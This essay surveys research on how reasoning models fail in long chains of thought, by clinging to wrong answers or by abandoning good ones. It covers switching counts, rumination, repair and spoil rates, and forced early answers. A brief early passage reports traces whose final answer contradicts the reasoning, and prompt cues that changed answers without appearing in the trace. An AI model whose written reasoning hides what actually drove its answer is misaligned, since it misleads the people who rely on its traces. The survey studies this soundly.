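# Overcommitment and indecision in long machine reasoning

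## The two failures and how they could be related

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Like other language models, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the question and everything the model has written so far. An easy question may take a few hundred tokens, while a competition problem commonly takes ten thousand or more.

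OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe. Raschka (2026) describes the recipe in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and training makes the text that led to a reward more probable. Nobody grades the individual steps. Traces grow long because extra steps, including ones that reverse earlier steps, sometimes turn a wrong answer into a correct one, and the basic recipe doesn't penalize length.

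The trace is the most accessible evidence of how a model went wrong, but it is imperfect. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the final answer contradicts the trace, and others in which a cue in the prompt was shown to change the answer but never appears in the trace. These models now solve research problems in mathematics, but how far their traces count as reasoning at all is still in dispute, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes.

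### Staying and leaving

In a long reasoning trace, a model has many chances to change course, and it can go wrong by changing too little or too much. Overcommitment is staying with a wrong answer or approach when the available evidence, or a little more work, should have led the model to abandon it. Indecision is abandoning good answers or approaches without good reason, or never settling on one.

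A model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and both counts include the 10 multiples of 10, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. In an overcommitted trace, the model adds 50 and 20, gets 70, and then checks its work by recounting the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 5. Both counts are right, so the model answers 70 without checking whether it counted any numbers twice.

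In an undecided trace, the model might begin with the same sum and identify the overlap. Before subtracting it, the model switches to last digits (numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 qualify, six in every ten). It then abandons that approach to count the numbers that fail the test, abandons that count too, reaches its token limit and guesses. Any of the three approaches would have given 60 within another line or two.

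| | The model stays | The model leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Current approach right** | Sound persistence | Indecision |
| **Current approach wrong** | Overcommitment | Useful revision |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) classified whole answers in a similar way to this table in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. They asked a model a question, then asked it to correct its own answer, and named the four possible outcomes: confident (right, then right), unconfident (right, then wrong), critical (wrong, then right) and stubborn (wrong, then wrong). They also point out that a model that gives a wrong answer twice may be clinging to it, or the question may be too hard, and the before-and-after record doesn't show which. The same limitation applies to this table, so the bottom-left cell includes some cases that aren't overcommitment.

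Something similar happens in the bottom-right cell. Leaving a wrong approach is sensible each time, but a trace that does so twenty times, always for another wrong approach, has still failed to settle. The table sorts single moves, and indecision can be a pattern over a whole trace. The amount of visible movement doesn't determine which cell a move belongs in either. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which tracks instability through changes in a model's token probabilities, acknowledges that a highly unstable stretch may be either a useful revision or a slide towards failure. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the abandoned approach was any good.

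### "Overthinking" and "underthinking"

Two popular terms in the literature fit these failures poorly, even though they seem to name them. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) used "overthinking" to describe an inefficiency, heavy computation on simple problems with little benefit. A model that finds the right answer to 2 + 3 and keeps confirming it for several hundred tokens stays in the sound-persistence cell throughout.

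Two papers use "underthinking" for different failures. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) introduced the term for abandoning promising approaches before developing them. A model that underthinks in this sense writes too much, and in the paper's data wrong answers used on average 225% more tokens than right ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim et al., 2025) later used the word in its everyday sense, for too little reasoning on hard problems. Its typical underthinker is a large model that writes no long trace. On the benchmark's hard tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.8% with about 700 tokens per question, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B, in its reasoning mode, scored 29.2% with about 13,000.

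The meaning of "overthinking" has also broadened. The survey by Hu and colleagues uses the term for redundant work on trivial questions, failure to stop after reaching a correct answer, and the rapid switching that Wang and colleagues call underthinking. Some later work has begun to separate these meanings. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches a correct answer early but ends with a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) likewise measures surplus length and lost accuracy separately, and examines whether the two are correlated.

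Harmful overthinking and underthinking in its original sense belong in the same cell of the table, because in both the model had something good and abandoned it. Neither term describes overcommitment. Trace length is a poor guide to which failure has occurred, since a model that fixes on a wrong idea can write a short trace, which looks like too little thought, or a very long one full of confirmations, which looks like too much.

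### Three rival answers

Some failed traces look stuck, while others look scattered. One account holds that these are two distinct failures, with different causes and different signs in the trace. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) take this view in *How Language Models Fail*, where they use token probabilities to separate "committed failure" from "persistent uncertainty". If they are right, one model can show both failures, on different problems or even in the same trace, and a fix for one might not affect the other.

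A rival account places every model on a single scale from overcommitment to indecision. Prompts and training move a model along this scale, so reducing one failure increases the other. On this view, the best anyone can do is find the right setting for each task.

The remaining possibility is that the difference comes partly from how researchers measure. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a test in which OLMo-3-7B answered the 1,319 grade-school word problems in GSM8K and then reviewed its answers. The same 533 answers were right before and after the review. This may not show that the model was steady, because in 432 cases the procedure recorded a decision to keep the old answer by default, without an explicit verdict from the model. A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31. But 650 of its first traces had hit a limit of 1,024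 tokens before finishing, so many of those changes may have come from comparing one unfinished piece of reasoning with another.

A reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 434 of 697 wrong traces contained no reasoning from which the returned number could follow. Some described a procedure but contained no arithmetic, and in others the model approved a number that had appeared before any counting began. If a reader labels such a trace "stuck" or "scattered", the label may describe text that had little to do with the answer.

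These accounts make different predictions. If the difference between the failures comes from measurement, changing the method while keeping the model and questions the same should change how a failure is labeled. If both failures lie on one scale, reducing one should increase the other. If they are distinct, some interventions should reduce one without affecting the other. More than one account could be partly true.

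### Repair and spoil rates

A small calculation makes the difference between steadiness and good judgement easier to see. The numbers are hypothetical, and no study measured them. Imagine a model that always holds one of two answers, one right and one wrong. Each further pass of reasoning repairs a wrong answer with chance r and spoils a right answer with chance s. If a share p of answers is right now, the share after one more pass is

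p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r.

The share stops changing when the answers gained equal the answers lost, which happens when (1 − p)r = ps. Solving for p gives a long-run share of r/(r + s), which depends on the ratio of r to s but not on the starting share. Each pass multiplies the distance from the long-run share by 1 − r − s, so the sum of the two rates determines how quickly the share approaches it.

| Repair rate r | Spoil rate s | Start | After 1 pass | After 10 passes | Long run |
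|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 60% | 62.8% | 76.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 60% | 61.4% | 70.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 60% | 58.0% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 60% | 59.0% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 60% | 65.4% | 87.8% | 93.8% |

Halving both rates makes the model switch less often but leaves the long-run share of right answers unchanged. When repair outpaces spoiling, as in the top row, the model takes longer to make the same gains. When the rates are equal, the model is as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so the share drifts towards 50%, and halving the rates only delays the loss. Suppressing all switching keeps the share at 60%. In the long run, that is ten points higher than with switching if r = s = 0.10, but more than twenty points lower if r = 0.10 and s = 0.02. A ban on switching therefore helps in the long run only if the starting share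 is above r/(r + s). Getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so that r rises or s falls without the other getting worse, helps from any starting point, as the bottom row illustrates.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same arithmetic for repeated rounds of self-correction in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, and found that it closely matched the measured accuracy of eight models over five rounds. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same two rates and credits Liu and Meng (2026) with reaching the two-state model independently. Reitich also shows how the break-even point rises with the starting share of right answers. For a pass to help, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the spoil rate when 75% of answers are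 right, and more than 19 times when 95% are right.

Zhang's counts show how misleading a single rate can be. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35.0% on the yes-or-no reading questions of BoolQ, and spoiled only 5.4%. Yet the larger model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points, while the smaller model's rose by 25.5, because they started at different accuracies. At these rates, repaired and spoiled answers cancel out at a starting accuracy of about 87% for the larger model and about 65% for the smaller one. The larger model started at 89% and the smaller at 17%. Neither is a reasoning model, and the tasks differ, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence of which model has better judgement.

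The one-scale account holds that r and s rise and fall together, and there is evidence for this. Yang and colleagues (2024) tried three prompts on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Averaged over three benchmarks, asking the question again repaired 29.3% of wrong answers and spoiled 9.1% of right ones. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered the rates to 14.6% and 3.8%, and one that asked for criticism raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%. The confidence prompt roughly halved both rates, as in the table.

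Training gave a different result. The same researchers fine-tuned the older Llama2-7B on a mix of examples that kept a right answer and examples that corrected a wrong one, and compared this with ordinary fine-tuning. On BoolQ, the repair rate rose from 42.8% to 57.8% and the spoil rate fell from 24.2% to 16.3%. Both rates also improved on GSM8K, though repair only barely. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, both rates fell. The BoolQ and GSM8K results show that the two rates don't have to rise and fall together, which counts against a single scale fully explaining both failures, at least for small models revising finished answers.

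The calculation leaves out a lot, including the fact that real problems have more than two possible answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) tracks the successive candidate answers within a trace and counts moves from one wrong answer to another, which the two-answer model cannot represent. It also finds that most reflection reaffirms the current answer.

Constant rates are another idealisation. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), the information gained from revision fell to near zero after the first pass. Constant rates predict some slowing, but a stop that abrupt would need r + s to be close to 1. A more natural explanation would be that some questions are easier to repair than others, so the first pass repairs those and the repair rate falls among the rest. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which had GPT-5.1 and other models repair their own programs, also suggests this, since recovery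 depended overwhelmingly on the task. The rates also depend on the set-up. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, Llama spoiled 114 of 419 right answers. With the roles reversed, Mistral spoiled 10 of 173.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a wrong answer is equally easy to repair whether the model has just reached it or has defended it for five thousand tokens. Yang and colleagues built this into their 2025 experiments by showing the model only its previous answer in each round, and they leave long chains of thought to future work. Reitich tested the assumption on a chain of two operations. Multiplying the rates for the separate steps gave two-step probabilities that differed from the directly measured ones by up to 13 percentage points within a sample, but by much less on average. A different model carried out each operation in that chain, whereas in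 a reasoning trace one model makes all the turns, with its earlier attempts still in its context.

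## Reading the written reasoning

The most direct way to look for overcommitment and indecision is to read the traces. Some researchers count how often a model changes its approach, and others label traces for behaviors such as repetition or doubt. Because the traces are long and numerous, another language model usually does most of the reading.

### Counting changes of approach

The study that introduced "underthinking" tested QwQ-32B-Preview and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, and two of the three models on graduate-level science questions. Wang and colleagues split each response into approaches at the points where the model changed approach. To find these points, they first read QwQ's responses and collected phrases that signaled a change, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find such phrases in every response and classify each one as a real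 change or only a habit of style.

All the models used more approaches on harder problems. Wrong answers contained 418% more switches between approaches than right ones on average, or a little over five times as many. But wrong answers were also about 3.25 times as long, and a longer text has more room for switches. Dividing one ratio by the other suggests that wrong answers switched about 1.6 times as often per token. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra length to the switching, but the counts fit equally well with a model that keeps writing because it hasn't found an answer, and switches along the way.

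Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, used a simpler count. A language model splits the trace into approaches, and each one shorter than a set number of tokens counts as underthinking. With a threshold of 100 tokens, the count on the MATH-500 benchmark rose steadily with the problems' difficulty ratings and was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On a set of competition problems, all six models they tested showed the pattern. QwQ-32B had the highest count overall, and among four sizes of a distilled DeepSeek model, the smallest had the highest.

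This measure doesn't account for whether the abandoned approach was promising. A model that sees within 80 tokens that an idea can't work, and drops it, still adds one to the count. The 100-token threshold would also exclude a typical approach in the paper's own example of underthinking, a DeepSeek-R1 response with 74 approaches of around 150 tokens each. Because the measure is a total, a longer trace tends to score higher even if the model switches at the same pace.

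How often a model appears to switch strategies depends heavily on the detector. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy in more than a million traces. Their detector counted a change only if the trace contained an explicit cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the strategy had really changed. It recorded doubtful cases as no change, and it found a change in only 6.3% of traces. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, where Wang and colleagues describe frequent switching, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report a rate of 4.96% in one tally and at most 0.25% in another. The two studies also differed in other ways, since R1 solved only about half the problems in this one and 92.5% of the hardest problems in the earlier one.

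### Judging the abandoned approaches

The number of switches doesn't show whether a model abandoned a promising approach, so Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish models that do this from models that don't understand the problem and try one hopeless idea after another.

Two other reasoning models were given each approach, along with the problem and its correct answer. Each model had to judge whether the approach could lead to that answer, carry it through to the end if so, and rate its confidence from 0 to 2. An approach counted as promising if at least one model gave it a 2. By this test, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one promising approach, often among the first few.

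The judges' mistakes could make promising approaches seem more common than they are. In a check on 90 final approaches whose correctness the researchers knew, the judges recognized 82.9% of the good ones and 81.8% of the bad ones, which means they approved about 18% of the bad ones as good. If such errors were independent, a response with six bad approaches would have a 70% chance of appearing to contain a promising one, and a response with ten would have an 87% chance. Errors on the same problem probably aren't independent, and early approaches may be easier or harder to judge than final ones. These calculations therefore don't show that the finding is noise, but the true share of responses with a promising approach could be well below 70%. The judges also knew the answer, so "promising" means that a strong solver who knew the answer could finish the approach, though the original model might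 not have.

The underthinking score uses these judgements to measure how much of a wrong response comes after the first promising approach. If a wrong response has T tokens, and its first promising approach ends after F tokens, the score is the average over all wrong responses of

1 − F/T.

If a response has no promising approach, F is set to T, so the response contributes zero. The first row below comes from the paper. QwQ correctly recognized that two equations described ellipses, then tried 24 more approaches and guessed. The other rows are invented.

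| Wrong response | First promising approach ends (F) | Total tokens (T) | 1 − F/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ's ellipse problem | 411 | 7,681 | 0.946 |
| Late discovery | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.250 |
| No promising approach | – | 9,000 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.399** |

The formula doesn't include the number of switches. If a model had left the ellipse idea after 411 tokens and defended one wrong approach for the remaining 7,270, its score would also be 0.946, although most of that trace would look like overcommitment. If the judges were right, a high score shows that a model left a good approach, but not whether it then kept switching or stuck with a wrong one.

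More accurate models didn't consistently have lower underthinking scores. On the hardest MATH500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ (92.5% against 84.3%) but had a higher underthinking score (65.4% against 58.2%). On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, R1 was again more accurate (73.3% against 46.7%) but had the lower underthinking score (37.0% against 65.0%). The score covers only wrong answers, so each model is scored on a different set of problems, and R1's AIME score would be based on only eight wrong answers if it attempted each problem once.

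### Going over the same ground

Other readers of DeepSeek-R1's traces had nearly the opposite impression. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that the model usually restates the problem, works through it once at length, and then reconsiders its work in a series of shorter cycles. Many of these cycles return to a formulation the model has already examined, which the researchers call rumination. On a grade-school problem about "2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber", R1 reached the right answer of 3 bolts and then repeatedly reconsidered what "half that much" referred to.

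One of their examples shows how hard it is to sort a whole trace into one type. The problem asks in how many ways eight people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 first treated the three as a single block and got the correct answer, 720. The block and the other five people make six units, which can be arranged around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, giving 120 × 6 = 720. In its second cycle R1 fixed Pierre's seat and got 240, which is the number of seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. In the 13th cycle it was back at 240, and the trace includes a question about which answer was correct. In the 18th it began a new formula and dropped it within a line, and in the 20th it got 480.

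In this trace, R1 doubted a right answer, returned to a wrong formulation, and abandoned a new idea before testing it. The trace could look scattered if we counted switches, or stuck if we counted repetitions. Short cycles are especially ambiguous. Marjanović and colleagues found that in some the model returns to an old idea, and in others it quickly abandons a new one. A measure based on length alone, such as the 100-token threshold, can't tell these apart.

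The researchers measured rumination as the share of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats. This share rose with problem difficulty, as switching did in the other studies, and they found some evidence that it was higher in wrong answers. They suggest two reasons why very long traces do badly. The model may take a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up (overcommitment), or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and end with another (indecision).

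The more prominent pattern may also depend on the task. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong traces from six open reasoning models, controlling for the problem, the model and the length of the trace. On visual grid puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", per 1,000 characters than right ones. On problems about relations between items, wrong traces had a five-word repetition rate 7.4 percentage points higher. Each model made only five to eight errors on the second task, so that result is tentative. Still, largely the same models produced hesitant-looking failures on one task and repetitive ones on the other, which makes it harder to label a model as the stuck type or the scattered type.

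Marjanović and colleagues also looked at two later models. Qwen3's traces had the same cycles as R1's, but the traces of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, were much shorter and lacked the visible rechecking and second attempts. For all three models, accuracy on a given problem still rose and then fell as the traces grew longer. A detector that searches for "wait" and "alternatively" would find little in gpt-oss-120b's traces, whether or not the model was failing in the same ways.

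### When declining to decide is right

Never settling is always a failure in mathematics, because there is an answer to settle on, but it isn't always a failure on other questions. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collected 345 dilemmas from fields such as medicine, business and journalism, and added descriptions of a "Character A" with different values. A model had to say whether the character would find an action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous. The right answer is yes or no if the character sees both sides but gives one priority, and "ambiguous" if the character endorses both equally.

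| Model | Clear-cut cases (% right) | Ambivalent cases (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.36 | 24.06 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 96.96 | 12.46 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 95.22 | 51.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.45 | 36.84 |
| GPT-4o | 92.73 | 38.37 |
| Mistral-123B | 85.22 | 62.90 |

Random guessing would get 33% on either clear-cut or ambivalent cases. GPT-5 scored lower than that on the ambivalent ones because it took a side in about three-quarters of them. Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the models that did best on clear-cut cases tended to do badly on ambivalent ones, and no model led on both. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because a model that takes sides more readily will tend to make fewer errors on clear-cut cases but more on ambivalent ones. At the extreme, a model that always answered "ambiguous" would get every ambivalent case right and every clear-cut case wrong.

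The models differ in more than their readiness to take sides, so a single scale from indecisive to overcommitted can't describe them fully. GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet were almost equally accurate on clear-cut cases, but Claude was about twice as accurate on ambivalent ones. Claude was therefore better at telling the two kinds of case apart, much as a model with a higher repair rate and the same spoil rate is better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

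Lee and colleagues then labeled the reasoning models' traces for two faults: "early commitment", which meant favoring one side too soon, and "overcommitment", which meant persistently pursuing it afterwards. Both labels appeared more often in failed traces than in successful ones. For the ambivalent cases, this is partly true by definition. The right answer is "ambiguous", so any wrong answer takes a side, and a judge reading back from it will easily find where the trace began to favor that side. The labels are more informative for cases in which the character's values change partway through the story. Here "overcommitment" meant sticking to the character's earlier view, and it was again more common in failed traces.

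In some of the stories of changing values, a character's beliefs are challenged but don't change. GPT-5 correctly identified the current view of 77.39% of these steadfast characters, but only 59.86% of characters who had moved from one side to an even balance. When it was wrong about a steadfast character, it had inferred a change that hadn't happened. When it was wrong about the others, it may have missed a change or again avoided the answer "ambiguous". So GPT-5 probably updated its view of a character too readily in some stories and too little in others.

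The wording of a trace could also conflict with its answer. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-3.1 often wrote phrases such as "might be acceptable" and then gave a firm yes or no. When asked about debiting a customer's account without consent to save an employee's job, Qwen wavered between two "maybes" before answering no. A reader would call the model undecided based on the trace but overcommitted based on the answer alone.

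The relationship between verification and success was inconsistent. Successful traces in CLASH contained less verification than failed ones. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), which labeled traces for 28 elements of reasoning, found a small difference in the other direction, with wrong model traces devoting 2.1 percentage points less of their content to verification than correct ones.

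### Comparing traces of the same question

Most of these studies compare right answers with wrong ones, and wrong answers are more common on hard questions. Hard questions also lead to more switching and repetition, so switching could be correlated with errors even if it doesn't cause them.

Differences in question difficulty can produce a large accuracy gap between traces with and without a switch, even when switching has no effect. Suppose a model switches in 10% of its traces on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. Whether or not it switches, it is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, traces with a switch are right 39% of the time and traces without one 72% of the time.

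The remedy is to compare traces of the same problem. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did this with 320,000 MATH-500 traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model they trained to reason. Across all problems, traces with a change of strategy were 18.4 percentage points less accurate than those without one. The gap shrank to 8.3 points when a regression compared traces of the same problem and adjusted for the randomness setting used in sampling. More than half of the apparent harm therefore came from the choice of problems, but a change of strategy was still a bad sign for this model. On cryptic crosswords, the same analysis found no clear effect in either direction.

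Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, made a similar comparison with a model that reasons much better. They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times, and used GPT-4o to mark which behaviors appeared in each trace. For each problem, they took the accuracy of the traces that showed a behavior and subtracted the accuracy of those that didn't. For example, if five of the eight traces contained a self-correction and four of those were right (80%), while one of the other three was right (33%), the difference for that problem would be +47 points. They excluded problems where all eight traces or none showed the behavior, since there was nothing to compare, and averaged the differences over the rest. They repeated the procedure with the version of the model not trained for long reasoning, and with a vision-language version, which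 takes images as well as text, on the visual mathematics benchmark MathVista.

Three of their behaviors resemble switching: self-correction (revising an earlier step), hypothesis testing (considering alternatives), and uncertainty acknowledgment (expressing doubt). The typical marker of hypothesis testing is "alternatively", which Wang and colleagues also used to find switches. The table gives the average difference in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

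| Behavior present | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-VL-Think (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +26.7 (20.3 to 33.4) | +7.8 (3.5 to 12.1) | +15.3 (10.3 to 20.7) |
| Hypothesis testing | +4.8 (1.7 to 8.2) | +2.8 (−3.1 to 8.5) | −0.5 (−3.8 to 2.5) |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | +0.6 (−2.1 to 3.4) | −9.4 (−16.8 to −2.8) | −1.7 (−5.4 to 2.0) |

When traces from the reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, were compared on the same question, self-correction went with much higher accuracy, considering alternatives with slightly higher accuracy, and expressing doubt with no difference. Across all the text models and questions together, traces that expressed doubt were 13.9 points less accurate than those that didn't. Question difficulty seems to explain part of that gap.

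The two studies measured different things in very different models, so this result may not contradict the one for Qwen2.5-1.5B. One looked for cases where the model abandoned a whole strategy, while the other counted any revision of an earlier step. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about a third of the problems, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking got about 88% of its attempts right. Changing course helps only if the model can find a better alternative, which the stronger model could do more often. The two columns for Qwen3 on text problems suggest the same, since self-correction was associated with a much larger advantage in the version trained to reason.

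The comparison doesn't refute Wang and colleagues either. It records only whether a behavior appears, so a trace with one change of approach and a trace with 25 count the same. The first change may usually help, while the twentieth may be a sign of trouble. MATH-500 was also fairly easy for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, while the underthinking study concentrated on the hardest problems available. In addition, GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labeling. This is a serious problem for "confidence calibration", one of the strongest behaviors in the study, because the judge has to decide whether the model's confidence fits the strength of its reasoning. Text traces with that label were right 99.6% of the time, which suggests that the label partly reflects whether the answer was correct. The self-correction figures are less affected because it's easier to see in the text whether a model revised a step.

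Nyandwi and colleagues also point out that comparing traces of the same question doesn't control for how well each trace is going. A model that has made an error has more reason to change course than one that hasn't. The timing of backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier point, fits this. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) tracked backtracking on AIME problems. At one of the middle levels in its classification of backtracks, 93–96% of right traces and over 99% of wrong ones contained at least one. The first one tended to come earlier in right traces, at around 2,000 words rather than 3,000 on the 2024 problems. In the last portion of the trace, the probability of backtracking was 0.21–0.25 in wrong traces and 0.04–0.05 in right ones. Late backtracking may cause failure, but a model that is still searching for its answer also has more reason to backtrack than one that has little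 left to do except write its answer down.

Prompting a model to reconsider comes closer to testing whether reconsidering causes a change in accuracy. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried Qwen2.5-1.5B a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers (about 23.3% of them) and spoiled 23,500 right ones (about 22.8%). Because these rates are so close, the gain came almost entirely from the model starting with more wrong answers than right ones.

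Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a harder set of mathematics questions, whereas spontaneous doubt had made no difference among answers to the same question. The instruction also changed other things about the traces, including how often the model's confidence matched its reasoning, so the fall can't be attributed to doubt alone.

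## Stopping, lengthening and editing the reasoning

With open models, researchers can test what a model would have answered with less, more or different reasoning, which a finished trace doesn't show. They can cut a trace short and make the model answer, keep the model writing after it tries to finish, or change part of the text and let the model continue.

### Forced answers

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tracked models' answers through their reasoning by forcing them to answer early. They split a model's complete reasoning trace into sentences. After each sentence, they gave the model the trace up to that point, added the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the first characters of an answer, and had the model complete the answer immediately. This gives a sequence of forced answers, starting with one from before the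 model has done any reasoning.

An eight-sentence trace for a multiple-choice question might give this sequence:

| Sentences of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced answer** | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |

The answer changes three times, from C to B, back to C, and then to D. The move to B is a brief flip, which Datta and colleagues define as a departure that reverses within three sentences. The move to D is a lasting switch, and sentences 6 to 8 don't change the forced answer. To filter out brief flips, the researchers smooth the sequence by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared several times in a row. If it must appear three times, the smoothed sequence changes only once, from C to D at sentence 7.

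They tested several Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b on answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with numeric answers, writing a search query, and choosing one software tool from a list. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with smoothed figures in brackets.

| Task | Answer never changes | Changes per trace | Brief flips per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% (67.0%) | 3.59 (0.61) | 2.02 |
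| Numeric answer | 19.4% (23.5%) | 7.15 (1.64) | 3.40 |
| Search query | 53.5% (63.0%) | 0.85 (0.41) | 0.26 |
| Tool choice | 97.7% (98.8%) | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.14 |

Averaged over the four tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last switch. Across all the models, answers flipped briefly about three times per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. The models almost never switched, even briefly, when choosing tools.

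The 32% average combines tasks with very different results, and the paper's title fits tool choice well but not arithmetic. On numeric questions, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in about four-fifths of traces. Its accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when it had to answer without reasoning, so reasoning must have corrected a wrong answer on at least 60% of those questions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by about 15 points.

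The 760-token average is also less reliable than it looks. It seems to cover only traces with a switch. If it included traces without one, each would count as 100% surplus, and the tool-choice figure would be close to 100% instead of 57%. Only about 12 of the 1,000 tool-choice traces contained a lasting switch, yet together they appear to have as much weight in the average as the several hundred such traces from the multiple-choice task.

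The measured amount of indecision depends on the smoothing. Qwen3-4B changes its numeric answer about seven times per trace in the raw sequences, but fewer than two times in the smoothed ones. Both counts come from the same model, questions and traces, so the gap is the kind of effect that the measurement account predicts. Many of the brief flips may only be differences between guesses. A model forced to answer before it has worked out an answer will guess, and the guess can vary with whatever the last sentence mentioned.

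### Early answers and overcommitment

An answer that never changes shows overcommitment only if it is wrong and the model could have corrected it. Datta and colleagues don't separate right unchanged answers from wrong ones, or switches that corrected an answer from those that spoiled one, so their results can't show which unchanged answers reflect overcommitment.

On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the harder tests, made up of expert-level questions, accuracy was 5.2%, and the forced answer never changed on 39.2% of questions. Even if every right answer was among those that never changed, the model held a wrong answer from start to finish on at least 34% of all questions, or 87% of those where the answer never changed. These traces could be cases of severe overcommitment, but the model may not have known enough to do better. Sampling the same questions many times would help to tell, because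 if some of the other traces reached the right answer, the model was capable of finding it.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also forced an answer after each sentence, but they measured the model's confidence too, using the probability of the answer's first token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model usually settled on its answer abruptly.

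Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on the task. On four benchmarks of mathematics, logic and science, gemma-4-26B-A4B reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. From then on, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every trace.

However, most of these traces were successes. The researchers kept only traces in which the model answered wrongly without reasoning and the full reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. That rule guarantees a large rise somewhere in the trace, but the rise need not happen in a single sentence. It also excludes traces in which the model kept its wrong answer throughout, which are the most likely to show overcommitment. In most of the remaining traces, the model was right to keep its answer after the boundary.

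Before the boundary, many traces contained at least one confident wrong answer that the model later abandoned. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with such a wrong answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went directly to the final answer. The same wrong answers also tended to recur when the model attempted a problem again. This suggests that certain problems tend to produce certain mistakes, and that much of the visible switching comes from working through them. But because of the selection rule, nearly all of these traces end in the correct answer, so they can't show how often a model fails to abandon a wrong one.

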